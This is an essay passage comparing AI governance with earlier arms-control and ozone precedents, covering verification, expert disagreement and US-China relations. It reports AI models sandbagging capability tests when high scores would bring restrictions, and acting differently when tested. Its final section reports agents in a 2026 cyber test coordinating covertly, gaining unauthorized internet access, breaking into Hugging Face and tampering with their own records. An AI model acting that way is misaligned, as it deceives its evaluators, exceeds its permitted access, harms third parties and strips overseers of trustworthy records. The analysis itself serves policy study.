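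## Where the AI case differs from the five precedents

Scholars were comparing AI with nuclear weapons years before scientists drew up red lines in Beijing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, and a few concern experts. In a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas drew on Adler's history of the ABM Treaty to argue that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies Haas's theory to campaigns by AI researchers, reports doubts that the experts on military AI were a coherent enough group to repeat what the ABM theorists had done.

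*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents Pugwash as a model, calling it a famous example of scientists helping to diminish nuclear arms. It cites the Nobel committee, which honoured the movement's efforts but did not credit it with any treaty. The paper's practical advice is sounder. It urges AI researchers to work on verification, as the Geneva seismologists did, and to learn how arms control experts think about stability and deterrence.

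Other writers think the analogy misleads. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, companies do most of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the cases differ, because nuclear history supplies concepts, shows what will fail and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study the history, but anyone who cites the treaties as evidence that AI scientists can win limits also needs to show that the cases are alike in whatever made scientists effective.

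The breadth of AI's uses matters less than critics suppose. Microbes are useful too, and the Biological Weapons Convention deals with this by banning them according to purpose. Verifying that purpose is the harder problem.

### Expert disagreement

The closest counterpart to the ozone assessments is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, published in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report considers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. From evidence published before December 2025, it concludes that existing systems could not cause this but were improving in the relevant abilities. It finds too little evidence to say whether the tendencies seen in laboratories would grow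 into such a danger. The report recommends no policies, so the group that produced it lacks the shared policy aim that Haas requires of an epistemic community.

Seven months later, a second group wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group, which included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might soon do most of the research that produces better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months. Its members want governments to require reports from companies, prepare ways to limit the pace of progress and negotiate international agreements.

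The 22 signatories give the policy proposals weight, but they openly acknowledge how uncertain the science is. Much depends on a quantity called r, which compares the growth of the automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, based on limited data, and say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration.

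*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time between generations of AI would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation took three months, about as long as some training runs take now, ten generations would take two and a half years, however large the gains.

Some prominent researchers disagree more fundamentally. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed fears that AI will escape human control. He took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor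 both contributed to the February report, but contributors need not agree with everything in it.

The largest survey of the field dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, though most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Some researchers have since become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had expected gradual progress, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

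The Montreal delegates reached a treaty without agreeing on the worst case, because anyone could calculate the build-up of chlorine. AI has no equivalent measure yet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that there is no commonly agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Anthropic says its systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March, but that is one company's measure of itself. Agreeing on a measure might help a treaty more than agreeing on the chance of extinction.

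Some campaigners want the uncertainty to count in favour of a ban. More than 1,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Expert disagreement would then keep the ban in place, but governments would first have to adopt it despite that disagreement, and their advisers would include some of the dissenters.

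### What outsiders can see

Unlike nuclear tests and CFC factories, a computer calculation releases no traces that cross borders, though the buildings, chips and electricity it needs are physical.

| Activity | What outsiders can detect | What they need access to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | Ground tremors, sometimes radioactive gas | Whether a small tremor was an explosion |
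| CFC production | Gas in the air and its rough origin | Which factory released it |
| Missile defence | Radars and launchers, by satellite | How well the interceptors work |
| Biological weapons work | Very little | What is in the tanks |
| AI training run | Large buildings, power supply, chip sales | What the chips compute, and from what data |
| AI model in use | Its answers, if the public can use it | What it does inside the company |

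Electricity use is of limited help in detecting AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, and a developer could spread a training run over several sites of that size. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. The work chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same computing would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

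Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and no published study gives a rate of false alarms. If, as an invented example, readings wrongly raised suspicion at a fifth of those 500 sites, inspectors would have about 100 suspicious places to choose from. That is about the number of unexplained tremors that American officials in 1960 expected each year. If five secret training sites were also on the list, three random visits would have about a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

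Counting chips is more promising because few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that set a threshold of computing power and require checks on everything above it. Such an agreement must specify the types of chip that inspectors will track. The paper covers specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics chips, and assesses only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which stopped inspection in 1963. Even good records would leave gaps. If a register covered 95 per cent of a hypothetical 10 million chips, the other 500,000 would be enough for 100 clusters of 5,000, although most of them would presumably be doing ordinary work.

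Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how they might do this. A developer would declare which models it had trained, and with what data and code. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. Devices on the cables between chips could record their traffic, and power sensors could show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. Security features built into the chips could also log their activity. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence would provide evidence that did not depend on the equipment.

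The accounting would have to be very accurate. If sensors could measure a site's computing only to within 5 per cent (another invented figure), a developer with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 of them.

Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress. Later research has tackled parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust, but others would have to judge whether the recorded work was legal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) covers checking declared work from the electric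 current that chips draw.

A limit on research would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a large, declared training run. Inspectors could search users' exchanges with AI systems for signs of such research, but users could disguise it.

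A finished AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that seismology does not have in detecting nuclear tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

A seismometer in Norway could record Soviet tests without Moscow's permission, whereas most of the technical methods for verifying AI agreements need equipment inside the other country's data centres. That makes them closer to on-site inspection, which Cold War governments resisted most. The history still gives some reason for optimism, because seismologists reached the standard Washington had wanted for a test ban about ten years after the 1958 talks. In a 2023 study that Hatz summarises, Mauricio Baker argued that negotiators could make AI no harder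 to verify than nuclear arms if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early.

### Scientists on the payroll

Four of the 22 people who signed the September paper list an AI developer as an employer: Pachocki, Clark, the economist Anton Korinek, who also works for Anthropic, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Rotblat said the same of Pugwash participants. A foreign government could still easily mistake the opinion of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for company policy, as Khrushchev mistook the views of a few Americans for a signal from Washington.

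Scientists have often worked for the parties that a treaty would bind. Bethe had helped to design nuclear weapons, and employees of companies that used CFCs sat on the panel that judged a phase-out feasible. Their inside knowledge was useful, but the seismologists of 1959 show the risk of such ties, because their readings of the same data followed their governments' positions.

The greater difference is who holds the evidence. Molina and Rowland did not need DuPont's permission to study CFCs, and anyone with the right instrument could measure the gases in the air. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the evidence about automated research will exist only inside those companies. They suggest mandatory reporting and independent auditors who work within the companies, and cite the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as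 a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted independent evaluators, according to HotNews.ro. The problem becomes much smaller if those evaluators can publish what they find.

Employment can also give AI researchers influence that Cold War physicists lacked. *Activism by the AI Community* treats AI researchers as workers as well as experts. Companies compete for a small number of them, so threatening to leave or refuse a project gives them bargaining power. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees objected. By contrast, the atomic bomb project continued after Rotblat left it. But pressure on one employer produces a company policy, which later managers can reverse.

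In 2026, staff and chief executives at the leading companies called for a slower pace of development. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that on 6 September Pachocki urged "extreme caution" and said he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily. These calls resemble DuPont's announcement of September 1986, when it accepted an international limit on CFCs that would also bind its competitors. No leading AI company has yet matched DuPont's decision of March 1988 to stop making CFCs by committing to stop building more capable systems whatever its rivals do.

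DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes. An AI company that slowed down would have no replacement product, though it could keep selling its existing models. Leading companies might still gain from a limit that made it harder for others to catch up, so their support does not prove that they accept the scientists' case. Chan and colleagues see a related danger, that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favoured. DuPont's motives were mixed too, but its change of position still helped the Protocol.

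### Chinese and American contacts

In a 2023 talk, Evangelista asked whether the history of Soviet and American scientists had lessons for relations with China. The scientists' meetings were special because unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviet citizens were rare during the Cold War. Contacts between Americans and Chinese people are much more extensive, so he thought talks between arms control scientists would stand out less. China's economy is also strong and growing relative to America's, whereas the Soviet economy was always smaller and in relative decline from the 1970s. The cost of an arms race is therefore less likely to push Beijing towards restraint.

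The rarity of contact between scientists may have mattered less to Pugwash than their access to governments. Millionshchikov wrote in 1972 that Pugwash was important because its participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled disarmament. A well-connected Chinese scientist could do this even if thousands of other Chinese people also knew Americans. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) quotes an account of Pugwash in which other unofficial channels made the conferences less visible but provided "alternate pathways to similar ends". With more contact, ideas may travel just as easily but be harder for historians to trace.

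Evangelista was thinking of nuclear weapons, but his questions about parity, access and linkage apply to AI as well.

Rough parity helped the superpowers accept limits on missiles. The gap between the United States and China in AI seems fairly small. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly released models, many of the best of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. But they warn that faster AI research could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Both governments might then prefer to keep racing, because the leader hopes to win and the follower fears being locked out. Hatz summarises a similar argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They expect no comparable bargain on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability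 would mean.

Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to the country's leaders, and whether those leaders could act on the scientists' advice if the security establishment objected. Chinese experts helped bring about a national AI safety association, which suggests that leaders listen to some of them. But the association's work is research and meetings, and there is no public case of scientists prevailing over the Chinese military.

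Linkage means that a quarrel about something else blocks agreement. Evangelista mentioned trade, the South China Sea and human rights in Xinjiang. With AI, one such quarrel is about the chips that inspectors would count. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese declaration of every chip might reveal some that had arrived illegally. But chips also give the two governments something to bargain with. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the bans.

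### Speed

The four proposals that reached a treaty took between seven and eighteen years. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and that the length of task agents can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend held for seven years, the length would double twelve times, from half an hour to about 2,000 hours, or a year's work.

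METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements, reported in January 2026 that the doubling time since 2024 had been only 89 days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The trend may not continue, and test results often overstate how useful a system is at work. Even so, a red line that scientists drew in 2024 could be out of date well before a treaty included it. By 2026, scientists in the dialogues had already moved from forbidding a cyberattack capability to limiting who could use it.

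This comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because scientists and diplomats did not spend those years negotiating. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text of the 1963 treaty in ten days, largely because a draft was ready, and the Geneva seismologists already had a network to offer when governments wanted a complete test ban. AI scientists could save time later by preparing definitions and verification methods now.

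The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews show how a treaty can keep up with a changing subject. Its interval of up to four years would be too slow for AI on current trends, but negotiators could choose a shorter one. In an intelligence explosion, shorter intervals would not be enough. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster about eighteen months after AI had fully automated its own research. A change to the Protocol's controls takes effect six months after the parties are notified, and at ten times today's pace those six months would bring five years' worth of progress. An AI agreement would therefore need limits that took effect automatically, or the power to stop work at once.

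### The incidents of 2026

Castle Bravo and the ozone hole each illustrated scientists' warnings with an event the public could understand. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. That summer, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported other cases of agents exceeding their limits in cyber tests.

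The incidents gave experts concrete examples to cite. Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate how AI systems might get around attempts to contain them, a danger many had regarded as theoretical. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents two months after the attack, though the timing does not show that the attack was the reason.

However, the attack was a much weaker political shock than fallout, which killed a fisherman and contaminated food far from any test site. The victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly organisations, and the harm stopped when people contained the agents. Ordinary people had little reason to fear for their families.

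The ozone hole offers a closer parallel, since it also harmed few people at first. British scientists measured it with their own instruments, and other researchers could fly through it to find the cause. In the Hugging Face case, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated independently, but OpenAI owned the agents' records. The hole also returned every spring, and anyone with the right instruments could observe it. After an AI incident, a company can fix the fault and present the matter as closed.

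Nine years passed between Castle Bravo and the limited test ban, and the test was not enough on its own to bring about the treaty. The discovery of the ozone hole led to an agreement sooner because governments were already negotiating. No comparable negotiation on AI was under way in July 2026, so it is too early to say that the incidents have failed to prompt a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to quick cooperation, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same.

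A worse incident could also lead governments to compete instead of agreeing on limits. Some of the writers Hatz reviews contrast today's disagreement about AI with the unified response to Hiroshima, but Stalin did not join that response and ordered a bomb of his own. A government that watched several hundred AI agents break into a company might decide that it needed to limit such agents, or to have more of them than its rivals.
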